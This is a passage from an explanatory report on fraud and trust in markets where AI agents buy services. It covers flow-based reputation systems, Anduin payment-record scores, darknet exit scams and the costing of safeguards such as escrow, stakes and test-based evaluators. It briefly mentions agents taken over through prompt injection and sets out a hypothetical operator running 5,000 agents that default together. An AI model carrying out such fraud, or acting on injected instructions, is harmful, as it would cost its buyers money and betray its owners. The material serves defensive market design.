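An influential early system, EigenTrust, relied on a list of trusted participants instead. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), when people often downloaded fake files from strangers on file-sharing networks. It gave each computer a single trust value that applied across the network, based on its past uploads. Ratings from trusted computers counted for more.

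The calculation works like a visitor moving from computer to computer. At each step, the visitor usually follows a rating to a computer that the current one trusts, but sometimes jumps back to one on the trusted list. A computer's trust value is the share of time the visitor spends there.

A cheat can raise its value by trapping the visitor. Suppose the visitor has a 15% chance of jumping back to the trusted list at each step. If the cheat creates one fake partner and the two trust only each other, a visitor who reaches the cheat goes back and forth between them until the next jump, and so visits the cheat an average of 1 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6 times instead of once. More fake partners don't raise the cheat's value further, because the visitor never jumps to them. If the jumps led to random computers instead, 10,000 fake names could receive most of the jumps.

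Donato, Paniccia and colleagues reported that EigenTrust worked very well against three kinds of group attack but poorly against a fourth, in which some malicious computers provided good files to earn trust, then vouched for others that provided bad ones. The visitor follows those ratings no matter how many bad files result, unless the computers that vouched lose trust for doing so.

### Maximum flow and cuts

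A flow-based trust score treats trust as a limited quantity. Each agent sets the most it would risk on each agent it has dealt with, and this amount is the capacity of the link between them. Trust passes along chains of links, and a chain can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link.

Suppose the importer's agent knows a freight agent and a dictionary service, and both have dealt with a translation agent that the importer has never used.

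| Chain | First link | Second link | Can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer → freight agent → translator | $30 | $10 | $10 |
| Importer → dictionary service → translator | $20 | $25 | $20 |

The maximum flow, the most that all chains can carry together, is $30. It is the importer's score for the translator.

A cut is a set of links whose removal would leave no chain from the importer to the translator. The freight agent's $10 link and the importer's $20 link to the dictionary service form a cut with a total capacity of $30. All trust has to cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the capacity of any of them. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut.

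In AgentValve, a payment protocol from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues use cuts to limit the harm from fake names. In their example, two honest agents each have a link to an attacker with a capacity of 10 (say, $10). The attacker creates four more names and gives the links among them capacities of up to $1,000. But every chain from an honest agent to any of these names must cross one of the two $10 links, so together the honest agents can send the attacker at most $20, whether it has four extra names or 10,000.

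This limit holds only if payments use up capacity. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that no fake name can score higher than the attacker, but each can have its own score. If buyers scored each name separately and trusted it with $20, an attacker with 10,000 names could collect $200,000.

Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces, dealt with this by reserving capacity for each purchase. It first checked whether the maximum flow from the buyer to the seller covered the price, and it permanently removed the reserved capacity if the buyer reported fraud.

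Maximum flow is less reliable for ranking sellers. As Loiseau notes, a cheat can't raise its own score with fake names, but it may still improve its rank. If some of the trust in a rival flows through the cheat, the cheat can lower the rival's score by deleting its link to the rival. Ranking sellers by the shortest chain prevents this, but a seller with one customer known to the importer would then tie with a seller that had a hundred.

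### How AgentValve handles a payment

AgentValve keeps its trust network in a program on a blockchain. Suppose the importer has a $50 link to the freight agent, and the freight agent has a $30 link to the translator. The importer's agent wants to buy the $20 translation job.

1. The importer's agent, or a search service, looks for chains with enough free capacity. It does this outside the blockchain, where computing is cheaper, and can split the payment among several chains.
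2. The program checks the proposed route. In a single step, it sends the $20 to the translator and reserves $20 on both links, so no other payment can use the same capacity.
3. The importer's agent leaves feedback, and the program updates the links.

| | Importer → freight agent | Freight agent → translator | Importer → translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $50 | $30 | None |
| While the payment is unresolved | $30 free | $10 free | None |
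| After positive feedback | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $50 | $30 | None |
| After negative feedback | $30 | $10 | None |

Unlike escrow, AgentValve pays the seller immediately, and a cheated buyer doesn't get the money back. AgentValve does limit the total that honest agents can lose. The freight agent doesn't compensate the importer either, but it loses $20 of the importer's trust, which gives it some reason to be careful about its own links.

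Zhang and colleagues prove that at any moment, honest agents can't lose more than the total capacity of their links to cheats. This limit covers unresolved payments and any others the program would allow, but not earlier losses.

The rules also imply a limit on total theft over time if every cheated buyer complains. Each stolen dollar removes at least a dollar of capacity from the links to the cheat. New capacity comes only from honest buyers' positive feedback or from the agents the system trusts from the start. A cheat and all its names therefore can't steal more than the value of their honest sales plus the capacity the trusted agents gave them.

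### Newcomers and malicious buyers

These trusted agents, which AgentValve calls TrustRoots, give newcomers their first links. A new seller can pay one of them a non-refundable $50 fee for a $50 link, so a seller who cheats until the link is used up only recovers the fee. Ten fake sellers would have to pay ten fees, and each TrustRoot can give out only a limited amount of capacity.

A new buyer with no links can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot. If it leaves positive feedback, it gets its own link to the seller. But somebody has to choose the TrustRoots and make sure they stay honest, so this open market still depends on a small central group.

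A malicious buyer could also cheat by paying for good work and then complaining, which would destroy capacity that honest agents need. But it first needs links into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest sellers and leaving positive feedback.

Suppose an attacking buyer has earned $100 of such links and AgentValve allows chains of up to six links. Each chain must use at least one link from the attacker's side to the honest side, which leaves at most five between honest agents. The attacker can therefore destroy at most $500 of honest capacity before using up its $100. In general, the damage is at most the amount the attacker has paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain.

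The attack may cost much less than $100, because the buyer receives services for its money and could persuade some sellers to give refunds. A buyer can also withhold feedback until the deadline and then make another payment along the same route, which blocks capacity without destroying it. If it pays one of its own identities, it gets the money back and loses little more than the network fees. Zhang and colleagues leave this attack largely unsolved.

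### The tests with 10,000 fake names

To test the limit on losses, Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They chose five groups of agents to play the attacker and added up to 10,000 fake names to each. The amount that honest agents could lose stayed equal to the capacity of their links to the group. Under rules that set spending limits by the number or value of positive reviews, that amount grew in proportion to the number of names, reaching 10,000 times its original size.

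These tests confirm that the program follows the theorem. They give little evidence of how easily an attacker could win honest agents' trust, because the researchers fixed the links in advance.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a payment over a single direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees. Such payments are common because 87% of the transfers in their data were between pairs that had traded before. A payment to a stranger needs at least two links. With eight links, it would cost about $0.11 to $0.56 at the same prices, and the buyer's feedback would add another $0.01 to $0.07. These fees are reasonable for a $20 job but far too high for the median x402 payment of $0.01.

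### Anduin's use of existing payments

AgentValve works only if agents adopt it and leave feedback. Anduin, from November 2026, instead calculates scores from payments that agents have already made. Ramji and colleagues built it from their record of 66 million x402 payments, in which 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 sellers a total of $6.1 million. They did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin most used in x402. Circle stands to gain if buyers come to trust these markets.

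Anduin starts with sellers that the buyer has already paid. Suppose the importer's agent pays a dictionary service, and a bookshop's agent pays both that service and a translation agent. These payments form a chain from the importer's agent through the dictionary service and then the bookshop's agent to the translation agent. The capacity of each link normally depends on how much money has passed between the two parties it connects.

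A cheat can still have fake customers pay its own translation agent at almost no cost, but those customers count only if they also pay the dictionary service, and the cheat doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a seller with no honest customers can't raise its score above the amount it has spent at other people's services, however many names it uses. The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the sellers that the importer already pays.

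Anduin has three versions of the score. In an example from the paper, the importer has paid the dictionary service $4. One other customer has paid the dictionary service and the translation agent $8 each, and a second customer has paid each of them $1.

| Version | How it uses the importer's $4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | The two customers share it | $4 |
| Summed flow | Each customer can use up to $4, so they contribute $4 and $1 | $5 |
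| Amplified flow | The two customers share two copies, or $8 | $8 |

A plain flow score can't exceed the importer's own past spending, but this limit leaves many sellers with tied scores. The other two versions also count agreement among customers as evidence, which separates the sellers better.

Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from 90 days of payments and used them to try to predict which new seller each buyer would pay next. The test covered 813 buyers, who had an average of 381 sellers to choose from. They also calculated how much a cheat would have to spend to get its own seller to the top of all 813 lists.

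| Method | Next seller ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The similarity rule resembles the recommendations on shopping sites. It counts how many customers of the buyer's known sellers have also paid a new seller. The flow score results use dollar amounts plus network fees as capacities. With a formula that gives large payments less weight, the amplified score ranked the next seller first for 23.6% of buyers.

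The amplified score therefore predicts about as well as the similarity rule but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% for the similarity rule. Counting customers makes first place very expensive because a cheat has to overtake the most popular seller in the market. But it predicts badly, and a place in the top ten costs only $848.

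The protection is weaker if buyers look beyond the first result or if a cheat chooses its victim. Getting into every buyer's top 25 costs $554 under the amplified score. Ranking first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291. A cheat would profit from spending that to steal the payment for one $500 job, especially as the $291 also buys real services. Anduin ranks sellers but doesn't limit how much a buyer pays them, so the buyer would still need escrow or a spending limit.

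### Payments show use, not quality

Buyers can't reverse basic x402 payments, so a seller that cheats 1,000 customers out of one cent each has the same payment record as one that serves 1,000 customers well. Anduin's test measured whether Anduin could predict purchases, some of which buyers may have regretted.

Repeat purchases are better evidence, since few buyers would keep paying a seller that sends them nothing. But 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in the 90-day record had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed, and others may have needed the service only once.

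Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller. With this measure, the amplified score ranked the next seller first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. A cheat would have to keep its fake customers active for weeks to imitate this, but a program can easily run thousands of them at once. The researchers did not estimate how much that attack would cost.

AgentValve uses feedback to measure quality, so it depends on buyers noticing problems in time. If the importer discovers a mistranslated safety warning after the complaint deadline, the program has already restored the capacity, and the seller can use it to cheat someone else. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but would also keep the capacity of honest payments reserved for longer.

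### When a known partner turns dishonest

A patient cheat can earn links the same way an honest seller does. Suppose it buys translations from a good agent for $20 each and resells them at the same price. After 50 sales with positive feedback, its customers' links to it have grown by $1,000, and its only net cost is the network fees. It can then take up to $1,000 in new orders, deliver nothing and leave.

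An attacker can also take over an agent that others already trust, by stealing its key or using prompt injection. In the example with two $10 links, suppose one of the two honest agents has links worth $500 from the rest of the network. If the attacker takes over that agent, the most that honest agents can lose rises from $20 to $510, with $500 through those links and $10 through the other honest agent's link. AgentValve still prevents fake names from adding to the loss.

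In Anduin, fake names can still raise a score if one trading partner is dishonest. Suppose the importer has bought $1 of good work from a seller that a cheat secretly owns. The cheat creates 100 fake customers, and each pays $1 to that seller and $1 to another of the cheat's names. The cheat keeps all the money except about $3.40 in fees, at the average of 1.7 cents per payment that Ramji and colleagues use. The second name's summed and amplified scores rise by $100. Its plain flow score rises by only $1, because all the chains share the importer's $1 link.

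The versions that predict best therefore depend most on every known seller being honest. Once a seller has cheated a buyer, the buyer can remove that seller from its own calculation, but it can't remove sellers that are still pretending to be honest.

### Thin markets and public records

Flow-based scores need a well-connected network, and agents don't have one yet. In the Ethereum data, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 possible payments of up to about $12 between agents that were already connected. For 44 of them, the chains between the two agents had too little combined capacity. AgentValve allowed only 41 payments when limited to four chains of six links each. Raising the limit to eight chains of ten links increased this to 50, but longer chains also let malicious buyers do more damage.

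A denser network would help a great deal. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, AgentValve allowed all the payments when they could use eight chains of eight links. Nobody knows whether a real market would develop so many links, since an agent that finds a good supplier may have little reason to try others.

Few agents in Anduin's data had enough history to be tested. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month. The test covered the 813 of these that bought from an established seller that was new to them. A new buyer gets no scores, and a new seller has none until somebody connected to the buyer pays it. Newcomers again have to accept worse terms, as Friedman and Resnick predicted, or find a sponsor.

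Both systems also use public records, so anyone can see who the importer's suppliers are, and a cheat can see which sellers its fake customers should pay. The importer could hide its suppliers by using a new address for every purchase, but each address would start without links or history. It could instead keep one long-lasting pseudonym, but anyone who connected that name to the firm could read its whole purchasing history.

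## Limiting what an exit scam can take

A patient cheat can earn real reviews and links, so a market also has to limit what a trusted party can take once it starts cheating. This applies to sellers who hold prepayments and to market operators who hold everyone's escrow and deposits.

### A seller who cashed in a good record

In early 2012, a Canadian dealer called Tony76 became the most popular seller on Silk Road within three months. According to O'Neill's *How the Deep Web's biggest 4/20 sale*, Tony then announced a sale for 20 April, a date that cannabis users celebrate. He offered big discounts and prizes, and accepted orders from outside North America for the first time. When parcels arrived late, he blamed the post, and customers whose orders had arrived defended him. He then complained that buyers were making false refund claims, and required everyone to finalize early.

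Within a week of 20 April, it was clear that nobody was receiving parcels ordered in the sale. Tony last logged in on 25 April. Estimates of the theft range from $100,000 to $250,000.

*Traveling the Silk Road* appears to describe the same exit. One of the site's five best-selling items stopped selling just after 20 April, and its seller was suspected of leaving many prepaid orders unfilled. Shortly before, the item's price had dropped by 20%, much more than in any other promotion.

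Tony could keep collecting money for weeks because an order that was never sent looks like a late one at first. Late parcels are also a very common complaint. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, sorted 32,574 negative ratings from four later markets and found that 60% were about delivery problems and 29% were about scams.

### Operators who took the whole market's money

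Evolution opened in January 2014 and became the largest darknet market after police closed Silk Road 2.0 that November. By March 2015 it had nearly 20,000 drug listings and sales of more than $4 million a week, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. In mid-March, users found they couldn't withdraw their money. The administrators blamed technical difficulties, and the site disappeared a few days later.

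Even the lower estimate of the theft, $12 million, equals about three weeks of Evolution's sales. At a 5% commission, the operators would have needed about 60 weeks to earn that much honestly. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) reports that almost none of the money had turned up by that August. One buyer told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that users should probably have expected the theft, since the founders had run a forum for credit card fraud.

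Incognito Market sold more than $105 million of drugs between October 2020 and March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*. Its users kept cryptocurrency in accounts at the site's "bank", so the operator could hold their money even when they had no open orders.

Sources disagree about when Incognito Market's payment problems began. Cybersecurity Help's *Incognito Market admins pull exit scam, extort users* says Bitcoin transactions stopped on 19 February 2024. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Incognito Market drug marketplace pulls multi-million dollar double scam* dates the failed withdrawals to 5 March. The administrators blamed changes to the withdrawal system, but by 6 March the press was reporting an exit scam, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). If the earlier date is right, users took about two weeks to understand what was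 happening.

The operator then demanded more money from sellers, between $100 and $20,000 depending on their status, and threatened to publish their records along with the rest of the site's 557,000 orders if they didn't pay. Many buyers had relied on the site to encrypt their messages and delete them later, but the operator said in the extortion note that the site had kept everything.

The U.S. Department of Justice estimates that at least $1 million in deposits was stolen, or about seven months of the market's average profit. Web3 Is Going Just Great estimates $10 million to $30 million. The operator, Rui-Siang Lin, pleaded guilty in December 2024 and was later sentenced to 30 years in prison. He was convicted of drug offences and money laundering, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who robbed a legal market would face.

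The police may have triggered the theft at Wall Street Market. The site had grown after a rival, Dream Market, announced it was closing, according to SiliconANGLE's *$30M stolen as popular dark web market pulls an exit scam* (2019). Courthouse News reported that sellers couldn't reach the money in escrow by 16 April 2019, and the site blamed its "bitcoin server". An official at the U.S. Department of Justice said the administrators had decided to steal the money just as the police began to dismantle the market. Estimates of the amount stolen range from $14.2 million to $30 million. German police arrested three administrators within about two weeks. In the meantime, a moderator demanded about $280 each from users who had included unencrypted details in support requests, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019).

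### How often markets end in theft

Two lists of closed darknet markets suggest that about half were exit scams. Brett Johnson, a reformed cybercriminal, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that all darknet markets are exit scams unless the police shut them down first.

| How the market ended | Soska and Christin | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operators apparently stole the money | 14 | 37 |
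| Operators closed it voluntarily | 6 | 24 |
| Police closed it | 7 | 7 |
| Hackers attacked it | Not listed separately | 10 |
| Unknown | None | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 83 |

The lists cover many of the same markets but sometimes disagree about why they closed. For example, one lists Black Market Reloaded as a voluntary closure and the other lists it as hacked. Operators can also blame hackers for their own thefts, so the true share of operator thefts may be higher.

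Many of the markets that closed voluntarily had barely opened and probably held little money. Of the 42 markets in the longer list that lasted at least 100 days, 22 ended in theft and only eight closed voluntarily. One of those eight was Agora, a market leader that let its users withdraw their money before it closed in 2015.

### Why the trade survived

Users quickly moved to other markets. Bhaskar and colleagues counted nearly 42,000 drug listings across the main markets just before Evolution disappeared, almost half of them on Evolution. About five weeks later, the remaining markets had 43,622. Nucleus and BlackBank had each gained about 5,000. BlackBank's operators ran off with their users' money that May, and Nucleus's operators did the same the following year.

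Listings are easy to copy from one site to another, so they probably overstate how quickly sales recovered. Soska and Christin estimate that confidence returned two to three months after a major theft or police raid. They infer this from the share of sales that went to cannabis, which carries lighter penalties and took a larger share in uncertain times. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* examined 24 unexpected closures and also found that trade by users who moved to another market recovered quickly. After police closed Archetyp in 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime described recovery as a routine that sellers, users and administrators had learned.

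The median drug listing cost about £40, so most buyers had little at stake at any one time. This helps explain why people kept using markets that so often robbed them. Suppose a market's operators steal everything in escrow once a year, and each payment spends ten days there. They take ten days of sales, or about 3% of the year's trade, which is less than the 5% commission that Incognito charged. Buyers and sellers can treat that as a cost of doing business, although a seller who loses ten days of income may not see it that way.

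For many buyers, the alternative of buying on the street was also worse. American undercover police who bought heroin that way were cheated 8.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Bhaskar and colleagues. On the online markets, between 0.9% and 3.2% of ratings for heroin were negative. The comparison is rough, because the police figures are older and a rating is not a laboratory test.

Morgenthaler and Childs note that some new markets welcome established sellers from closed markets as "refugees" and waive their joining fees. This helps honest sellers, but it also removes the re-entry cost for anyone who used the old market's collapse to cheat customers.

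### When leaving is most tempting

An agent profits from an exit scam when the theft is worth more than the future income it gives up, so the risk is highest when the balance it holds suddenly grows or its expected future income suddenly falls.

Sheep Marketplace had 1,407 drug listings when police closed Silk Road in October 2013 and 8,457 four weeks later. At the end of November it vanished with its users' money. Black Market Reloaded had a similar rush of new users, but it announced its closure and gave them time to withdraw. Operators who hold a large balance don't always steal it, but their users depend on them choosing not to.

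Wall Street Market's operators had a different reason to leave, since they could expect little future income once the police were closing in. An agent's owner may face a similar deadline if the supplier of the agent's model announces when it will retire the model. Customers can look up that date too, and should be more careful about paying in advance as it approaches.

Sellers with falling sales also have less to lose. Bhaskar and colleagues found that when 10% of a seller's ratings in one month were bad, sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with poor ratings were also more likely to leave. This suggests that many departing sellers had failing businesses, unlike Tony, who left at the peak. The data don't show how many of them kept customers' money when they left.

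Warning signs before an exit are easier to recognise afterwards, because honest sellers also hold sales and ask for early payment. Shortly before Sheep disappeared, according to Vice, one user noticed that two sellers had slashed their prices, listed drugs they had never stocked before and demanded early payment. The sellers plausibly blamed the market's withdrawal problems. *Traveling the Silk Road* found 20,884 reviews that mentioned finalizing early, and only 1.6% of them gave a bad rating, about the same as for all reviews. As on AlphaBay, some buyers may have written those reviews before they could know that a parcel was missing.

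For markets, the evidence is weaker. Soska and Christin saw a short dip in sales before Evolution's exit, but their data for those weeks were incomplete. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Evolution's revenue more than doubled between October and February. Failed withdrawals were a much clearer sign, but they usually came too late to help.

### Calculating the exposure

When customers pay a seller in advance, their total exposure is roughly:

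orders per day × average payment × days until customers stop paying

Suppose a translation agent gets 50 orders a day at $20 each, and customers need three days to realise that it has stopped delivering. The agent can take 50 × $20 × 3 = $3,000 in that time.

The same calculation gives a plausible figure for Incognito, whose sales averaged about $85,000 a day. Fifteen days of incoming payments would come to about $1.3 million, which is consistent with the official minimum of $1 million.

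But a cheat can choose when to leave and can hold a sale first, as Tony did. If a discount brings the translation agent 500 orders a day at $20, the exposure rises to $30,000, so a market that bases its limits on normal trade will set them too low. The table shows how several measures would affect this exit sale, again assuming a cost of capital of 3% a month.

| Measure | Most the seller can gain | Cost to an honest seller with 50 orders a day |
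|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | None |
| Customers notice within two hours | $833 | Very little |
| Orders above twice the normal rate go through escrow | $6,000 | Slower payment on very busy days |
| Cap of $2,000 on prepaid, undelivered work | $2,000 | Must use escrow for orders above the cap |
| Stake of $3,000, which a cheat loses | $27,000 | $90 a month |
| Payment three days after delivery, if nobody complains | Nothing, if it delivers nothing | About $120 a month, if jobs take a day |

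Fast detection greatly limits what an exit scam can take, and agents should be much better at it than people waiting for goods in the mail. A buying agent can report a missing file the minute it is late, though bad work may take much longer to notice.

An alarm on sudden growth works best if it triggers stricter terms instead of a ban. An honest seller whose discount attracts 500 customers can then still serve all of them, but has to wait for some of the money. The market could also tighten terms when a seller suddenly asks for more prepayment. It can focus on a few accounts, because the top 1% of sellers in Soska and Christin's data made 51.5% of all sales.

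### Caps, stakes and cheap names

A cap on prepayments should grow more slowly than a seller's record, so that a well-known seller never holds enough to be worth stealing. Suppose the cap is $20 times the square root of the number of completed jobs. A seller with 100 jobs can then hold $200, and one with 10,000 jobs can hold $2,000. If the larger seller does 50 jobs a day at a profit of $12 each, $2,000 is less than four days' profit, so leaving with the money makes sense only if the seller was about to stop anyway.

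This rule is easier to get around when new names are easy to create. If the owner spreads the same 10,000 jobs over 100 names, each name has a cap of $200, for a total of $20,000. A cap that grows more slowly than the number of jobs therefore rewards owners for splitting up their business. The market can remove this reward by applying one cap to all of a principal's names, if it can identify the principal. Otherwise, it can require a stake for each name as large as that name's cap.

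As with random audits, the stake has to stay locked after the last job until customers have had time to complain. This also helps in the last round of the trust game, because a seller with no future sales can still lose its stake.

If a market divides a cheat's stake among its victims, the cheat can recover some of it by posing as victims. Suppose the cheat takes $20 from each of 150 real customers and creates 1,350 fake customers who claim the same loss. If the market divides a $3,000 stake equally among all 1,500, the cheat gets $2,700 back. Destroying the stake prevents this, but then the real victims get nothing. Escrow is better for them because their money never reaches the cheat.

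### Keeping the operator from taking it all

Delayed payment protects buyers from sellers, but it leaves more money with whoever holds the escrow. If 1,000 translation agents each make $1,000 in sales a day and wait four days for payment, the escrow holds $4 million.

In February 2014, after someone stole at least 4,400 bitcoins (then worth about $2.6 million) from Silk Road 2.0, the site's operator said in a statement reproduced by Wong that "no hosted escrow service is safe". The operator promised to split the keys through multi-signature payments, but until these were ready, buyers would have to pay sellers early. This left no money in escrow for the operator to steal, but it again let sellers take payment without delivering. Bad ratings rose from 0.9% in January to 2.1% in July, though early payment may not have been the only reason.

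Evolution had advertised multi-signature escrow before its operators disappeared. According to Soska and Christin, the escrow didn't work as intended and few people used it. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that people found the extra steps too much trouble. The extra steps should be less of a problem for agents, since software can check before every payment that no single party can move the money alone.

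If a program holds the escrow, the danger is an administrator who can change its rules. A compulsory waiting period before changes take effect reduces this danger. For example, if the wait is seven days and every job settles within four, buyers and sellers can finish their current jobs and leave before a bad change applies.

Agents can also avoid keeping spare money on a market. Incognito's users left deposits in its bank, perhaps because moving them was a nuisance, but an agent can withdraw its balance after each sale if network fees are low. It could also withdraw one cent every hour as a test. If a test withdrawal fails, the agent should immediately stop depositing money, even if the market's operators blame server problems.

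None of these measures would have stopped Incognito's extortion, because the operator had the users' messages as well as their money. The importer's agent should encrypt each order itself, with the seller's key, so that the operator can't read it, although the operator would still know who traded with whom.

### When thousands of names default together

One operator could run 5,000 agents and have them all cheat at once. The following scenario is hypothetical, inferred from how agents work and what people have done in other markets.

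An operator runs 5,000 agents, each with its own name. Each agent completes 20 honest $1 jobs at a profit of 60 cents each, so the operator earns $60,000 while building the agents' records. Then every agent accepts one prepaid $20 job in the same minute and none of them delivers, which gives the operator another $100,000.

Most of the earlier measures fail here. No name exceeds its cap, receives an unusual number of orders or has more than one late job. Fast detection doesn't help either, because the theft is over before the first file is due. The importer also gains nothing by spreading 20 orders over 20 sellers if the same party runs them all.

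Some steps of this plan already happen separately. Xiong and colleagues found operators registering agents in bulk on Ethereum, and all the sellers that Lei and colleagues questioned intended to cheat near the end. For now, the main obstacle is probably a lack of victims, since the operator would need 5,000 real customers with $20 jobs at about the same time.

Measures that add up across names still work. If each of the 5,000 names needs a $20 stake, the operator must lock up $100,000 and will lose all of it. With escrow, the operator gets nothing for undelivered work. A flow-based limit like AgentValve's also works, because all the names share the capacity of their links to honest agents.

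A market could also limit the total prepayment that its newer sellers hold combined. With a limit of $5,000, the 5,000 names could steal at most $5,000 between them, and further orders would go through escrow. But honest newcomers would share the same $5,000, and a cheat could use it up by sending prepayments to its own names.

The same limit would also help when nobody means to cheat. Thousands of honest agents may run on one model, and a faulty update or a widely copied prompt injection could make them all fail at once. Customers would lose as much as in a planned theft, and the agents' owners could lose their stakes for a fault they didn't cause.

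## Choosing a combination: three worked cases

Every safeguard costs something, so a buyer should use only the ones that a purchase needs. The answers to four questions settle most of the choice:

1. How much could the buyer lose? This includes any damage from relying on bad work, as well as the price.
2. Can anyone check the result, and how soon? If a check is possible before the seller gets paid, escrow can prevent most losses. Otherwise, money has to stay locked up until the quality shows, or the buyer needs a way to find the seller afterwards.
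3. Will the buyer and seller deal with each other again? If so, the buyer can pay in small instalments and stop when one goes wrong.
4. What would a new name cost the seller? A buyer who relies on a seller's record shouldn't entrust it with more than its owner would lose by starting again. A good record is not enough, because it can make theft more tempting, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues.

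Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, including how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone. For example, a bad email draft does little harm, but nobody can take back a bad email once an agent has sent it.

The answer to the first question rules out many safeguards. Suppose one new seller in five would keep the money, and an evaluator who charges $1 would prevent this. The evaluator saves the buyer 20% of the price on average, so hiring one makes sense only for purchases above $5.

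### A one-cent data request

The importer's agent buys about 1,000 shipping quotes a month at one cent each. It can't afford to protect each payment, because an evaluator may charge at least $1 and the network fees for one payment through AgentValve start at about four cents.

But the agent will need more quotes tomorrow, so it can treat each payment to a new seller as a trial. It pays one cent, checks that a plausible quote arrives, and drops the seller if it doesn't. If a fifth of sellers never deliver, the agent wastes a quarter of a cent on average for each working seller it finds. A limit of ten cents a day on trials caps the loss at about $3 a month, even if every new seller is a fraud. The limit has to cover all new sellers together, because a cheat can return under another name.

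The agent can choose which sellers to try by using a ranking like Anduin's, which needs only public payment records and some computing. Ramji and colleagues found that 30 days of records worked better than 90 for predicting a buyer's next seller. The amplified score ranked that seller first for 24.7% of buyers with 30 days of records and 22.8% with 90, partly because the longer record added more rival sellers. For a buyer with no payment history, they suggest starting with a list of vetted sellers.

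A false quote can do far more damage than a missing one. If the importer signs a $5,000 shipping contract because of a quote that is 4% too high, it loses $200. For important decisions, the agent should therefore buy quotes from three sellers and use the middle one. If 50 quotes a month are this important, the extra quotes cost $1 a month. The importer could still lose up to $200 if two of the three quotes are too high.

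This arrangement can fail because new names are free. A freight company that wanted to overcharge the importer could run all three sellers and set the middle quote. The ranking offers little protection, since getting one seller into the top 25 for all 813 buyers in Ramji and colleagues' test would cost an average of 68 cents per buyer. A better defence is to include a source whose owner the importer knows, such as a shipping line's price list.

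### A $500 programming job

The importer now wants a program that combines stock lists from four warehouses. It may never need this programmer again, but tests can show within minutes whether the program works. The importer's agent writes a specification and some tests, and sends the tests to an independent evaluator. It gives the programmer a cryptographic fingerprint of the tests instead of the tests themselves, so the programmer can't write code just to pass them and the importer can't change them later.

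The importer puts $500 in escrow and the programmer puts up a $50 stake. The programmer sends the finished program to the evaluator, who forwards it to the importer only if it passes. The escrow then releases $400 and keeps $100 for another 30 days, in case the program fails in real use.

With 40 tests, a program that gives wrong answers for 10% of inputs passes them all only about 1.5% of the time. But an honest programmer's program that gives wrong answers for 1% of inputs would fail at least one test about a third of the time, so the programmer should get one chance to fix it and try again with fresh tests. A second try raises the bad program's chance of passing to only about 3%. A fraudster who collects $400 for a pass and loses $50 otherwise would need a chance above 11% to expect a profit.

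The table assumes that the job takes two days and that capital costs 3% a month. The costs of writing and running the tests are guesses.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the tests | $10 |
| Paying the evaluator to run them | $5 |
| Locking up the $500 payment for two days | $1 |
| Locking up the $50 stake for two days | 10¢ |
| Delaying $100 of the payment for 30 days | $3 |
| Network fees | A few cents |
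| Total | About $19 |

This is less than 4% of the price. Tomašev and colleagues describe an arrangement that could be cheaper, in which the seller gets paid unless the buyer objects by a deadline and puts up a deposit as large as the seller's. If the buyer does, a panel decides the dispute. If a panel costs $20 and buyers object to one job in 20, the average cost per job is $1, compared with $5 for the evaluator. But a buyer whose agent crashes before the deadline has to pay for whatever arrived.

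Tomašev and colleagues warn that a program that passes the tests could still hide a way to attack the buyer later. The importer should therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read the stock lists but can't reach the internet or the firm's other files. The largest direct loss is then the $400 already paid, if the program is useless in a way the tests missed. The importer could lose more if it ordered goods based on wrong stock figures.

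The programmer's name hardly matters here because the importer doesn't rely on reviews. The name can be a day old, and fake reviews don't help. But the arrangement can fail if either the programmer or the importer secretly controls the evaluator.

Tests like these should give the same result each time, so either side can ask a second evaluator to rerun them. The fingerprints of the program and tests show whether both evaluators used the same files. An evaluator caught lying can lose its own stake, which must be large enough to cover all the jobs it is handling.

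### A $20,000 study

Finally, the importer wants a study to advise which of three cities to choose for a new warehouse. The study costs $20,000, and the importer will sign a $150,000 lease based on it. After about six months, the importer will be able to tell from sales whether the warehouse was a good idea. The importer doesn't expect to need another such study for years.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part. That helps with the study's rents and customer interviews, which might account for $6,000 of the price, but not with its recommendation. Suppose the adviser could save $8,000 by leaving the analysis to a cheap model that writes convincing reports.

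A large stake could deter this, but the warehouse's result is weak evidence of the adviser's effort. Suppose the result is bad 30% of the time after careful advice and 50% of the time after careless advice. Carelessness then raises the chance of a bad result by 20 percentage points. By Qazi's formula, the penalty for a bad result must be at least $8,000 / 0.2 = $40,000. The market could hold back the remaining $14,000 of the fee and require a $26,000 deposit.

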